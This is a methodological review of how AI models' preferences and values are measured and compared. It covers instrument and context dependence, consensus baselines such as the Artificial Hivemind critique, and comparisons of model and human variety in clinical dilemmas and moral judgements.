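Li and Ni distinguish the conditions specified in a result from those left open. If the result is that two models agree in forced choices, the measurements only need to be reliable within that format. But if the result is that two models have similar values, with no format specified, differences between formats count as noise.

In the research sprint paper *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) estimated how large those differences are by keeping the models and outcomes fixed and varying only the instrument, meaning the type of prompt used to elicit a preference. The 15 outcomes concerned the models themselves, such as shutdown, losing memory between conversations and being able to leave a distressing interaction. Hung tested eight models with five instruments and five repeats, for 11,400 elicitations in all.

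Of the five instruments, one gave models a forced choice, another asked them to predict their own upcoming choice, and a third asked for an exchange rate between two outcomes. The other two offered points with a rising penalty and recorded where the model stopped collecting them. One described the penalty in numbers and the other in words.

Hung's analysis needed a score in every cell, so he dropped three models with missing scores: Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, which is a different fine-tune of the same Llama base model. He then divided the variance in the remaining five models' scores:

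| Part of the variance | Size |
|---|---|
| Ordering of outcomes shared by all models and instruments | 0.188 |
| Ordering shared by all models, but only within one instrument | 0.312 |
| Ordering particular to one model, whatever the instrument | 0.028 |
| Ordering particular to one model with one instrument | 0.196 |
| Differences between repeats | 0.328 |

Instrument dependence is the share of the model-specific part that changes with the instrument. It is 0.196/(0.196 + 0.028), or 0.876 when calculated from the unrounded values. If two models' preferences differ in a forced choice, most of that difference will probably not reappear with another instrument.

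This figure needs a baseline because the instruments differ in precision, so the estimate would be above zero even if all five measured the same preferences. A forced-choice utility came from 30 comparisons, while a stopping point came from only five levels of cost. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same dimensions, in which each model's answers on all five instruments came from its own single set of utilities. Instrument dependence in these simulations averaged 0.278, with a 95th percentile of 0.365 and a maximum of 0.442. The estimate from the real data was far higher, and it stayed between 0.777 and 0.934 when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that suited one of the instruments poorly.

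In the same table, the four parts other than differences between repeats add up to about 0.725. Two models asked with the same instrument share the first two parts, so their expected correlation is (0.188 + 0.312)/0.725, or 0.69. One model asked with two different instruments shares the first and third parts across them, for an expected correlation of only 0.30. Two models asked with different instruments share only the first part, which gives 0.26.

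Two different models given the same prompt format therefore look much more alike than one model given two formats. A study that used only one format would report the 0.69, but more than 60% of the similarity behind that figure is specific to the format.

Comparing split halves within one format would miss differences between formats. With five repeats, Hung's variances imply a reliability of about 0.92 within a single instrument. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports split-half reliabilities of 0.927 to 0.995 for its questionnaire. These figures show how consistently the questionnaire distinguishes models, but not whether another questionnaire would distinguish them in the same way. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) separates the two issues by retesting models on identical scenarios after three to four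 weeks and giving sensitivity to framing its own score.

Hung calculated a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model's particular profile of preferences would carry over to new instruments and repeats. The score was 0.348 with five instruments and five repeats. Doubling the repeats raised it to 0.378, while doubling the instruments raised it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

These results come from five models and 15 outcomes, all about AI welfare, where models may have unusually weak preferences. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes include asteroid strikes and large sums of money, which probably keep the same rank in any format. The results also depended on the instrument more for some outcomes than for others. Whether a model would rather keep or lose human oversight carried over well between instruments (0.894), but for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's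 weights, Hung found no stable difference between models.

Disagreement between instruments may also be something other than noise. Forced choices and predictions of those choices ranked the outcomes almost identically (correlation 0.99), and the two tests that offered points correlated with each other at 0.86. But forced choices correlated with those two tests at only 0.01 and −0.29. The negative value could be an error, because Hung had to write part of that test's wording himself. If it is not, a stopping point may measure something different from a choice, such as how strongly a model follows the instruction to collect points. Then a model could have stable values that a single score cannot capture, and researchers would need to test convergence separately for each type of question.

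Hermes 3 illustrates how noise can look like disagreement. Only 37% of its answers were usable, and its correlation with every other model was 0.26 or lower, including 0.05 with Llama 3.1 70B. The low scores might mean that fine-tuning gave the two models different preferences, or only that Hermes was measured poorly. Hung acknowledges that he cannot tell which from his data.

### One model in five contexts

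A model's preferences also depend on the task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models forced choices between all pairs of 50 outcomes, both with no context and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They fitted separate utilities for each context.

The overall order was stable, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.96 between a model's rankings in two contexts, but many individual outcomes changed rank. Of 2,500 comparisons of an outcome's rank in two contexts, 21.9% showed a significant difference, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Rewording the prompt had less effect than changing the context. In a related experiment that ranked countries with Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons,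 while paraphrasing the prompt did so in 10%.

Exchange rates varied more across contexts than ranks did. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided one utility by the other in every context and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. The largest was typically 2.47 times the smallest (the median across pairs). The median was 1.89 for pairs that compared a sum of money with a human life, so the price a model puts on a life can nearly double with the context. Two models could therefore rank outcomes almost identically and still make very different trade-offs.

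Trhlik and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, as the most sensitive to context. It had significant rank changes in 33% of comparisons, against 12% for Llama 3.1 8B. But the average change was almost the same, at 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Claude could have more significant changes simply because it answers more consistently, which makes a change of a given size easier to detect.

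Differences between models can be compared with this variation within a model. Two models that correlated at 0.90 across all 50 outcomes would be less alike than a typical model is to itself in two contexts. For outcomes about human life, however, a model's rankings in two contexts correlate at only 0.88 on average, so two models that correlated at 0.90 there would be about as similar as one model is to itself.

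## Agreement that the questions themselves produce

A null model that assumes unrelated answers is too easy to beat, because nearly everyone who understands a question about peace and war prefers peace. A more demanding null model assumes that respondents share an understanding of the questions. Researchers can then measure how much agreement remains beyond what that understanding explains.

### The Artificial Hivemind

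The fullest demonstration of the difference is a study of open-ended text, not values. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models requests with many good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time, and concluded that different models independently arrive at similar ideas. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS (University of Washington Allen School, 2026).

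Jiang and colleagues took 100 requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They used an embedding model to turn each response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists, and compared the lists by cosine similarity. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. As a baseline, they paired responses at random from the whole collection and found similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

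Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is far too weak because it compares answers to different requests, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.11. Two responses to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, so they will be more similar than that no matter who writes them.

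Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter null pairs responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Jiang and colleagues had shared the responses from 43 of their models, and Schaeffer and colleagues sorted these by idea in two ways. A clustering algorithm grouped the responses to 50 requests by their embeddings, and Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea of each response to 15 requests from its text.

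| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | not given | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels from text) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, same model (Jiang and colleagues) | not given | 81% | 61% |

Between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas reach the 0.8 threshold, compared with only about one in 2,000 unrelated pairs, so the threshold is less demanding than it seemed from the unrelated pairs alone. Some effect remains, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

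That remaining effect mostly reflects models repeating themselves. The 61% comes from pairs of responses by the same model, whereas most of the different-idea pairs come from two different models. A floor of about 0.71 is therefore a better baseline for the between-model averages of 0.71 to 0.82. The general correction, (S − c)/(1 − c), turns that range into 0.67–0.80 when c is 0.11, but into 0–0.38 when c is 0.71. These figures are rough because the two studies used different sets of models and requests.

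The stricter null could set the floor too high or too low. It could be too high because all the responses come from language models, and if models share a writing style, that may raise the similarity of different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found no sign of this in answers to different requests, where pairs from one model scored 0.111 and pairs from two models 0.109, but style might matter more within a topic. The floor could be too low because it includes only pairs with different ideas. Two people asked for a metaphor about time would sometimes both choose a river, so people would also score above the floor on average.

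When Schaeffer and colleagues put the request to 15 newer models, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river and 13.6% mentioned weaving. Among the 43 original models, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, one about rivers and one about weaving. That description was therefore wrong, though the responses are if anything more concentrated than it implied. Time also produced some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

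People might favour the river too, since the metaphor goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers to find out, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models. Human comparisons exist for other creative tasks. The journalist 刘 (2026), in *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化*, describes a divergent-thinking test of 22 models and 102 people in which the models' ideas were individually more original than people's but more like one another.

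Embedding similarity is also a crude measure of whether two responses share an idea. If one pair shares an idea and another doesn't, the first has the higher cosine only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Hu, Underwood and colleagues, 2026) found that models share meaning but differ in form, and that embedding similarity hides this.

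Jiang and colleagues also measured convergence by pooling 1,250 responses to each request (50 from each of 25 models) and picking out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average. If every model's responses were unlike every other model's, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how many models to expect if it made no difference which model wrote a response. A random draw of 50 misses any given model with probability 0.125, so it should include about 25 × 0.875, or 21.9, models. Eight is somewhat nearer to 1 than to 21.9, but nobody knows how many of 25 human writers would appear in such a group.

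Jiang and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They say that some convergence between models is statistically expected, that the river and weaver clusters may oversimplify the responses, and that embedding similarity may miss some creative variation.

### A consensus part and a distinctive part

In a study of values, the counterpart of the shared request is the consensus profile, the average pattern of answers that nearly every respondent shares, such as preferring health to illness. Psychologists have worried about it since at least 1955, when Lee Cronbach pointed out that someone can seem a good judge of other people just by knowing what the average person is like.

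The usual solution, which *A More Complete Picture of Personality* describes, is to divide each person's profile into two parts. The normative part is the sample's average on every trait, and the distinctive part is the person's deviations from those averages. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, explains that similarity and normativeness overlap, so two people may look alike only because both are close to average. For a model A and an outcome i, the split is:

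u_A(i) = c(i) + d_A(i)

where u is the model's utility, c is the consensus and d is the distinctive part. An invented example shows how much difference it can make:

| Outcome | Consensus | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A peace treaty | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cheaper train tickets | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A new opera house | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A new football stadium | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Longer queues at the post office | −1 | −1 | −1 |
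| A war | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The two models' utilities have a correlation of 18/22, or 0.82. But their deviations from the consensus have a correlation of −1, because the models deviate in opposite directions on the only two outcomes where either deviates.

Suppose the consensus accounts for a share s of the variance in each model's utilities, and the distinctive parts are unrelated to it. If the distinctive parts correlate at r_d, the overall correlation is:

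r = s + (1 − s) × r_d

Solving for r_d gives (r − s)/(1 − s), which is the general correction with the consensus share s as the chance level. In the example, s is 20/22, or 0.91. If two models have an overall correlation of 0.90, their distinctive parts therefore correlate at 0.5 when s is 0.8 and at zero when s is 0.9.

*Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* applies the method to couples. The researchers averaged the scores for each strategy for managing emotions, separately for men and women. They then subtracted these averages from each person's scores and correlated the partners' remaining profiles.

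Subtracting the human average removes the consensus only if the models hold it as strongly as people do. If two models held it 1.5 times as strongly, with more extreme utilities for both peace and war, half of the consensus would remain in both models' utilities after subtraction. If the consensus has ten times the variance of each model's own deviations, what remains would correlate at 0.71 between the models even if their deviations were unrelated. A researcher can avoid this by fitting a line that predicts each model's utilities from the consensus and keeping only the deviations from that line.

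### How much agreement a consensus can produce

People largely agree on how to rank values. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared how samples from many countries ranked ten broad values. They found a common order, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, and the rankings of 83% of samples correlated with it at 0.80 or higher. Using data from Singapore and the United States, they also showed that a group's ranking is easy to misread without this baseline. For example, ranking benevolence first does not set a country apart if nearly every country does so.

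If two respondents correlate with the consensus at a and b, and their deviations from it are unrelated, their expected correlation with each other is a × b. Two samples that each correlate with the consensus at 0.80 would therefore correlate with each other at 0.64 even if they had nothing else in common, and at 0.90 they would correlate at 0.81. Individuals usually lie further from the consensus than sample averages do, so two people would usually correlate less.

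This could also explain similarity that rises with capability. If weak models correlate with the human consensus at 0.6 and strong ones at 0.9, the expected correlation between two models rises from 0.36 to 0.81, even if their distinctive parts remain unrelated. In the study of self-driving-car dilemmas, larger models' preferences were closer to people's, which is some evidence of such a trend.

Goel and colleagues built the same reasoning into CAPA, their similarity measure for exam questions. In the earlier example, two unrelated models with 90% accuracy were both right on 81% of questions. If each question has four options and the models choose wrong answers at random, they will also give the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time. Their accuracy alone produces agreement of about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, their CAPA score is (0.900 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or 0.46.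 Cohen's kappa would be 0.87 if the answers were spread evenly over the four options, because its chance level would be only 25%.

An older measure called error consistency also corrects for accuracy but does not use the probability a model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues give an example where this omission makes it overestimate similarity.

CAPA has no exact counterpart for values, because a consensus is an average of opinions and, unlike the right answer to an exam question, depends on who is sampled. Two models can both know a right answer without being alike in any other way. Agreeing with a consensus takes more than understanding the question, since a model could fully understand what a war is and still prefer war to peace.

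### Random pairs and contested questions

Researchers can also allow for the consensus without estimating it, by using as a baseline randomly paired respondents, who answer the same questions and so show whatever agreement the questions produce. *An exploratory study of perceived and actual similarity in extraversion* compared 30 pairs of friends among Japanese female students with 30 random pairs. The average gap in attitudes towards breaking the law was 0.10 between friends and 0.21 between random pairs, but the average gap in extraversion was 0.18 in both groups.

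For AI models, a baseline of random pairs can test whether particular pairs, such as models from the same developer, agree more than others. It cannot show whether all models have converged, because the randomly paired models would have converged too. Testing that claim requires a baseline of random pairs of people.

A further option is to score contested and uncontested questions separately. The researcher first puts the questions to people and sorts them by how much people disagree. Suppose 600 of 1,000 yes/no questions are uncontested and the other 400 divide people evenly:

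| Pair of models | Agreement on uncontested questions | Agreement on contested questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 98% | 50% | 78.8% |
| R and S | 90% | 62% | 78.8% |

The two pairs have identical overall scores, but P and Q agree on contested questions no more often than two coin flips would, so their score reflects only what nearly everyone accepts. R and S agree on contested questions more often than that, which is better evidence of convergence.

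Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. They compared the average human ratings with those of language models and of reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. The models' ratings matched the human averages less closely for responses that people disagreed about, and also for responses that had similar average human ratings.

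Some of this drop can come from the selection. When every item in a group has a similar average rating, there is little variation to correlate. If the spread of human ratings halves and the models' errors stay the same, a correlation of 0.60 falls to 0.35. A study that compares models on contested questions should therefore also report how well pairs of people agree on those questions.

### Why the models' own average is the wrong consensus

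Estimating the consensus from the models' own answers removes the convergence that the researcher is testing for. Researchers may be tempted to do this because most studies of models' values have no human answers to the same questions.

As with the developers' profiles on LM Arena, subtracting the average of m models makes the mean correlation between their distinctive parts −1/(m − 1), whatever the models answered, provided those parts all have the same variance. Three models end up with a mean of −0.5 whether their utilities correlate at 0.99 or at 0.10. For 23 models, the number in Mazeika and colleagues' study, the mean would be −0.045. If a researcher grouped models by capability and subtracted each group's average, any rise in similarity with capability would also disappear, provided the groups were the same size.

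Subtracting the average of a mixed roster creates a different problem, because the result depends on which models are included. Suppose ten strong models have utilities that correlate at 0.8. If the roster contains only these models, subtracting their average gives a mean correlation of −0.11. Now add ten weak models whose preferences are unrelated to anyone else's. The average of all 20 models contains only half of what the strong models share, so subtracting it leaves the other half. The mean correlation among the strong models rises to about 0.51, although none of their answers has changed. Jo and colleagues saw the same effect with exam questions, where OpenAI's models looked correlated only after other developers' models joined the roster.

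### Taking the consensus from people

The consensus should therefore come from outside the roster. With human answers available, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Put the same questions to a sample of people, in the same format, and fit utilities to their answers.
2. Average the utilities of half of the people to get the consensus.
3. For each model, fit a line that predicts its utilities from the consensus, and keep the deviations.
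4. Correlate the deviations for every pair of models.
5. Do the same for pairs of people from the other half of the sample.

The last step uses different people because subtracting a group's own average pushes the correlations among its members below zero. This applies to humans as well as models, and lowering the human correlations this way would make the models look more alike by comparison.

The sample of people must also be large enough, because any error in the estimated consensus enters every model's distinctive part and makes unrelated models look alike. If people's deviations from the consensus vary as much as the models' do, subtracting the average of n people's answers gives unrelated models a spurious correlation of 1/(n + 1), which is 0.17 for five people, 0.05 for 20 and 0.01 for 100.

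The choice of people to average also affects the result. If models tend to hold opinions that are common among Americans but not elsewhere, subtracting a worldwide average leaves those opinions in the distinctive parts, where they count as agreement between models. Subtracting an American average removes them. Either average can be appropriate, depending on whether the aim is to test if models share more than people in general do or more than Americans do.

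Correcting for even a well-chosen consensus can remove too much. Schwartz and Bardi explain the common ranking of values by what societies need to function. On their account, the ranking reflects values people really hold, and not just that they understood the survey. If every model came to prefer peace to war, that agreement would matter far more than agreement about opera houses, but the method would discard it.

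A similar problem arises in research on couples. Partners with similar personality profiles may be happier only because both have desirable traits. The usual advice is to subtract the average profile. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* instead keeps the profiles intact and includes their positivity as a separate predictor.

Studies of AI models could likewise report both how closely each model matches the consensus and how strongly the models' distinctive parts correlate. The table below shows changes that start or end with the same models but mean different things.

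| Models | Correlation with consensus | Correlation between distinctive parts | Overall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the consensus | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| Close to the consensus | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Close to the consensus, with other preferences in common | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.96 |

The rise from 0.49 to 0.85 comes entirely from models adopting preferences that most people hold. The smaller rise from 0.85 to 0.96 comes from models sharing preferences that differ from people's.

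## Individual people as the reference distribution

Researchers can do more with a human sample than subtract its average. If they keep each person's answers separate, they can measure how far people are from the group's average and from one another, and then measure the models in the same two ways.

A researcher can measure how far each model lies from the average person and compare this with how far each person lies from the average of all the others. That average excludes the person being measured because including them would make them look closer to it. The researcher can also average the distance over all pairs of models and compare it with the average over all pairs of people.

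A study that reports only how far models are from the average human view can't show whether models are more alike than people, because that depends on the distances between pairs. Suppose people's views on some question are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Twelve models that all score 7 would be closer to the average than a typical person is, yet identical to one another. Twelve models spread from 20 to 30 would be as varied as people, though none would resemble any person.

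### Fifty clinical dilemmas

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) made both comparisons with VALUEPRISM, a test of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically defensible options. In one, doctors must decide whether to keep a very premature newborn with severe brain bleeding on a ventilator, as her parents ask, or switch to comfort care. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, some because medical evidence alone would settle the decision.

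Twelve models, each from a different developer, answered every case ten times in January 2026, with instructions to advise the patient as an experienced physician. Twenty-five physicians in the United States answered every case once.

The test covers four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness to everyone affected). For each value, an option scores +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. A logistic regression then estimates how much weight a respondent gives to each value:

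log[p/(1 − p)] = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Here p is the probability of choosing the first option, and each Δ is the first option's score on a value minus the second's. If the first option promotes autonomy and the second violates it, Δ_A is 2. The weights w become shares that add up to 1:

share of value v = exp(w_v/0.262) / Σ exp(w/0.262)

Chandak and colleagues chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated agents. At this setting, a value whose weight is 0.262 higher than another's gets a share about 2.7 times as large. The four shares make up a respondent's profile, and the distance between two profiles is their Jensen–Shannon divergence.

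In the physicians' pooled answers, autonomy received 44%, beneficence 29%, nonmaleficence 15% and justice 13%. The highest share went to beneficence in GPT-5.2's answers (68%), to nonmaleficence in Claude Opus 4.5's (53%) and to justice in DeepSeek Chat's (45%).

### How far the models lie from the average physician

Chandak and colleagues resampled the panel 10,000 times and measured how far each physician diverged from the pooled profile of the others. The median divergence was 0.053 and the 95th percentile was 0.147. Eight of the 12 models fell below the 95th percentile, ranging from Gemini 3 Pro at 0.016 to Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.128. Kimi K2 (0.149), Sonar Pro (0.150), Grok 4 (0.167) and GPT-5.2 (0.176) were above it.

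Staying within the 95th percentile is a lenient standard, since only one physician in 20 would fail it. Ten of the 12 models lay farther out than 80% of the physicians. If the models were like randomly chosen physicians, we would expect only two or three to lie that far out.

The models also tend to differ from the physicians in the same direction. All 12 gave autonomy a smaller share than the physicians' average of 42%, with Gemini the highest at 31%. Six gave it a smaller share than any of the 25 physicians did. So although the models differed in what they put first, they all gave autonomy less weight than the physicians did on average. Distance from the centre can't show this, because it ignores direction.

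The count of four outliers is fragile. In July 2026 the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.2. Its preferred option differed from GPT-5.2's on only six of the 50 cases, but those changes lowered its divergence to 0.141, just inside the threshold, even though its profile was still 69% beneficence.

The scores are also open to dispute. When eight physicians rescored the options without seeing the original scores, the models' ranking by distance from the physicians stayed broadly the same. But only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only two kept the same order of all four values. Comparisons of distance are therefore more reliable than statements about what a particular model values most.

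### Whether the models are as varied as the physicians

The average divergence was 0.0998 between two models and 0.1135 between two physicians, a difference of −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.064 to 0.040). In a permutation test, Chandak and colleagues pooled all 37 respondents, divided them at random into groups of 12 and 25, and recalculated the difference 10,000 times. The random differences were at least as large as the observed one 69% of the time.

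The researchers found no evidence that the models are less varied than the physicians, but they add that this doesn't establish that the two groups are equally varied. Relative to the physicians' 0.1135, the confidence interval runs from 56% less varied to 35% more varied, so the results are consistent with models being half as varied as physicians. To show that the groups are about equally varied, a researcher would need an equivalence test, which requires deciding in advance what difference is too small to matter.

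The study could have reliably detected only a large difference. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.027, so the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.074. That is about 65% of the physicians' average divergence.

The permutation test has another weakness, because it shuffles physicians, who favour autonomy, together with models, which don't. The differences between shuffled groups therefore reflect a population with more spread than either real group. Subtracting each group's average weights from its members' weights before shuffling would avoid this.

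### One answer from a physician, ten from a model

The physicians answered each case once and the models answered ten times, so the physicians' profiles may be noisier, and noise makes respondents look more different than they are. Asking the median model once would have produced nearly the same profile, though, because at least nine of its ten answers matched in 82% of cases. The noise in the physicians' profiles depends on how consistently they would have answered the same cases again, which the study didn't test.

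The profiles are sensitive to small changes in the answers. By a rough calculation, switching three or four of 50 answers in favour of autonomy raises its weight by about 0.26. A respondent with 25% on every value would then have 48% on autonomy and 17% on each of the others. The divergence between those two profiles is 0.04, more than a third of the average between two physicians. A few changes of mind could therefore account for a good part of the physicians' apparent variety.

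If this bias makes the physicians seem more varied than they are, correcting it could erase or reverse the small gap between 0.0998 and 0.1135, which would weaken the case for convergence. But it would also move the physicians closer to their own average, so more AI models would count as outliers. Chandak and colleagues found signs of this when they estimated all the respondents jointly, using a statistical model that pulls poorly measured individuals toward their group's average. The same four AI models exceeded the physicians' 95th percentile with a probability above 97%, and four more did so with a probability above 85%.

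Comparing decisions gives a different result from comparing profiles. Pairs of models chose the same option in 60–92% of cases, and pairs of physicians in 38–82%. The physicians' kappa of 0.244 implies average agreement of about 62% if chance agreement is 50%, so the pair of models that agreed least still agreed about as often as an average pair of physicians.

Some of this gap could also be noise. If a physician would repeat their own answer with probability r, the expected agreement between two equally consistent physicians is:

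observed agreement = ½ + (true agreement − ½) × (2r − 1)

Suppose two physicians' settled views agree on 76% of cases, the middle of the models' range. With r at 73%, their single answers would agree on only 62%. The physicians would then seem much less alike than the models, even though their settled views agree about as often. The formula assumes that people waver equally on every case, but they probably waver most on cases that divide them anyway, which would make the real effect smaller.

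### Studies in which models cluster more tightly

Most other comparisons with individuals find that models are more alike than people, sometimes by a wide margin.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found the widest gap between how similar models are to each other and how similar people are. The study turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions. Each question has four possible actions, and each action expresses one of ten broad values, such as security or benevolence. A respondent's profile is the share of choices that went to each value. Correlations between pairs of profiles ranged from 0.99 to 1.00 among ten models and from −0.79 to 0.98 among 47 people.

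Much of that contrast could come from unequal measurement. Nine of the models gave 75,000 answers each and the tenth gave 7,500, while each person gave 107. If the true shares for the ten values have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, two respondents with identical values who each gave 107 answers would correlate at only about 0.7. The ranges also aren't comparable, because there are 45 pairs of models and 1,081 pairs of people. With ten values per profile, three or four of the 1,081 pairs would fall below −0.79 even if people's profiles were unrelated to each other.

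Huang and colleagues also repeated five questions in the same session with the options reordered, and people gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. That is low, though chance agreement with four options is only about 25%. One check would be to draw 107 answers at random from each model and recalculate the correlations. If they stayed near 0.9, sampling noise from having only 107 answers could not explain the gap, though people's inconsistency might still explain part of it.

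In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) matched the number of answers more closely and found a much smaller gap. They took 500 items from ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and had three people from a pool of five label each one. A typical item asks whether an excuse for not doing something is reasonable. Pairs of people agreed on 88.1% of labels, and pairs of frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) on 91.2%. Kappa was 0.755 for people and 0.815 for the models.

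With three respondents and two labels, an item is either unanimous or split two to one, so these averages mean that about 18% of the items split the people and 13% split the models. The gap is about two standard errors if only the choice of items is random. It also comes from five people and three models, and might have been different with others.

The gap was wider for the reasons behind the labels. When people judged an everyday action wrong, they ticked one or more of ten moral principles, such as harm or promise-keeping. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two respondents as the number of principles both ticked divided by the number that either ticked. The overlap averaged 0.42 for people and 0.69 for frontier models. Part of this difference may depend on how many principles each respondent ticks. If two respondents tick principles at random, their average overlap is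 0.10 when each ticks one and 0.20 when each ticks three. On questions about justice, however, four smaller open models agreed with one another on their reasons less than people did (57% against 73%).

In the One-Word Census, which asks models to name things such as a tree or a tool, Parikh compared their answers with those of US undergraduates from around 2004. Across the 20 categories with human data, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Oak, for example, was 95% of the models' trees and 31% of people's. Country was one of two exceptions. When asked for one, 66% of people named the United States, presumably because they lived there, while the models named it only twice in 820 answers.

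Parikh's census pools eight answers from each model, so a model that repeats itself makes the answers more concentrated. Parikh therefore also gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with a full list of human answers. The models still varied less than people. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's, and the models' answers were as varied as 2.2 equally common answers, compared with 8.9 for people. This is the clearest evidence that a population of models can be less varied than a population of people, although it is about words rather than values.

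*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied the values that people and models mention when they explain a moral judgement. It used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and 51,776 human judgements with explanations. An automatic classifier sorted the values in the explanations into 60 groups. The ten most common values for each made up 81.6% of mentions by the ten models and 35.2% of mentions by people. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. VALUEPRISM's models gave autonomy little weight, so models may mention a value often without it determining their judgement.

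Russo and colleagues matched the number of answers by asking each model about a dilemma as many times as people had commented on it, about 32 times on average. Because each model repeats itself more than 32 different people would, the answers to a dilemma would be less varied even if the ten models had quite different values. The results therefore combine the low variety of each model's own answers with the similarity between models, and only the similarity between models is convergence. The models also read shortened retellings of the dilemmas, which GPT-4o-mini wrote to keep the models from recognising the forum, while people had read the originals, which offered more details to comment on.

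### Closer to the average than most people are

A respondent can also be unusual by lying too close to the centre. In *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025), 75 models and 376 US adults rated the importance of six qualities in an AI system, such as performance, social good and agency (acting with little human direction). The researchers compared each respondent's ratings with the human average, after subtracting each profile's own mean:

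profile fidelity = r × 1/(1 + RMSE)

Here r is the correlation with the average profile, and RMSE is the typical gap between the two profiles. Of the 75 models, 56 scored higher than the median person.

Lau and colleagues warn against reading this to mean that models are more human than humans. People differ from their average in idiosyncratic ways, whereas a model that always gives typical answers lands near that average. Similarly, in VALUEPRISM, Gemini 3 Pro's distance from the average physician is smaller than 93% of the physicians' distances, which makes it unusual among physicians.

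Nearly all of the agreement in this study comes from agency, which both groups rated far below the other five qualities. Models gave it an average of 1.8 out of 10, and people gave it 3.6. The two groups' average ratings correlate at 0.98 across all six qualities, but at only 0.04 without agency. People's averages for the other five are so close together (6.7 to 7.5) that their order means little, but there is hardly any evidence that models reproduce that order.

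The models' ratings also varied less than people's. On the five qualities other than agency, the standard deviations were 0.4 to 0.9 for models and 2.2 to 2.6 for people. But the models' averages on these qualities were between 8.8 and 9.8 on a scale that ends at 10, which leaves little room for disagreement. On agency, where the models' ratings were far from the top of the scale, the standard deviations were much closer, at 2.0 for models and 3.0 for people.

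### Why the results differ

The choice of questions probably explains some of the disagreement between these studies. The physicians who screened VALUEPRISM's cases removed those with an obvious answer, and in 24 of the remaining 50, no more than 70% of the panel chose the same option. Most of Machidon and colleagues' items have an answer that nearly everyone accepts. Models that share the common view on easy questions may still differ on hard ones. The choice of questions can't explain all of the disagreement, since Huang and colleagues' questions also came from real dilemmas and the models they tested hardly differed.

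The unit of comparison matters at least as much. VALUEPRISM finds similar variety when it compares profiles of four values, but more agreement among models when it measures agreement case by case. The paper's formula turns a modest difference in weights into a large difference in shares. Huang and colleagues compared profiles by correlation, which ignores how strongly each respondent favours a value. The same two models could therefore look different on VALUEPRISM's scale but almost identical by correlation.

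The level of human variety that models are compared against also depends on which people a study samples. Physicians share training and a professional code, so they may vary less than the public, which would make their variety easier for models to match. The five annotators in the ethics study share a broadly Central European background. Reddit commenters choose which dilemmas to answer, and probably prefer ones they have something to say about.

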